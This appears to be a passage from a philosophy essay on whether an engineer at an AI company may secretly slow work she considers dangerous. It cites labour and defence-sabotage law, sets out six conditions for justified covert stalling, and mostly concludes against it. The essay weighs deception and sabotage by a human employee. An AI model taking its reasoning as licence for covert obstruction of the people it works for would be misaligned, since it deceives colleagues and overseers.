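In 1972 the English Court of Appeal decided that railway workers had broken their contracts by following the rule book to the letter in order to disrupt the trains. Lord Denning, one of the judges, compared them to a driver who deliberately takes a passenger to the station so slowly that the passenger misses the train. If openly working to rule can break a contract, secretly working slowly for the same purpose probably can too.

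Stalling defence work carries a risk of prison. Under American federal law, a person who damages defence materials or premises in order to obstruct national defence can get up to 20 years. Someone who deliberately makes defective defence material can get up to ten years in peacetime, and up to 30 during a war or a declared national emergency. These laws cover damage and defects, so working slowly might not break them. But an engineer at a military contractor who deliberately let faults through to cause delay could be committing a serious crime.

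The law does not settle whether secret stalling is right, since helping a runaway slave was once illegal. But an engineer who breaks the law of a reasonably just country needs a stronger justification than one who stays within the law.

### What a defender would have to show

Taken together, the objections suggest that stalling is justified only if all of the following are true:

1. The project threatens grave harm to people who have not accepted the risk, and the evidence would persuade informed people who do not already share the staller's views.
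2. She has tried open resistance, or it would be hopeless or would put lives in danger.
3. Stalling would reduce the harm by more than her best honest option, which may be to leave.
4. The difference is large enough to outweigh the harm to the people she deceives, including colleagues who may get the blame.
5. She does not make the technology more dangerous by stalling, or have to do serious harm herself to keep her post.
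6. She would allow someone with the opposite aim to stall on equally good evidence.

An official in a genocidal state might work in an office that prepares lists of people for deportation to death camps. The evidence would be overwhelming, and no honest expert disputes that mass murder is wrong, so the unilateralist's curse would hardly be a concern. If she objected openly, the state might kill and replace her. She would owe no loyalty to her superiors or to colleagues who know what the lists are for. She could also safely allow others to stall on equally good evidence, because such evidence would hardly ever support a bad cause.

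Even so, she might not be justified. If the police have another list, her delay saves nobody. If she can keep her post only by handing over some of the names on time, she is helping to kill those people. If nobody else understands the records, she might save more lives by disappearing. But if her delay gives people time to escape and she does not have to send others in their place, she is right to stall and to lie about it. Arendt wrote that it is "not everybody's business to be a saint or a hero", and whether she has a duty to stall depends partly on the danger to herself.

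The engineer works for a lawful company, and experts disagree about how dangerous its models are. The harm she fears could be even greater than genocide, and the people at risk have not agreed to it. But many informed people would not find her evidence convincing. She can object, sign a petition or resign without risking her life, even if none of these is likely to stop the company. Stalling would probably gain her little or no more time than leaving. Her managers might make up the lost time by cutting safety tests, and most of the colleagues she deceived would have done nothing wrong by their own standards. She would also have to accept that a colleague who feared the harm from delay, and had equally good evidence, could secretly hold up the safety tests. On these facts, she would not be justified in stalling.

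If she found clear proof that the next training run was likely to cause a catastrophe and that the company was hiding it, she could take it to the government or the press. Proof that strong would make an open warning far more effective, and stalling might then be justified for the few days it took somebody to act on the warning.
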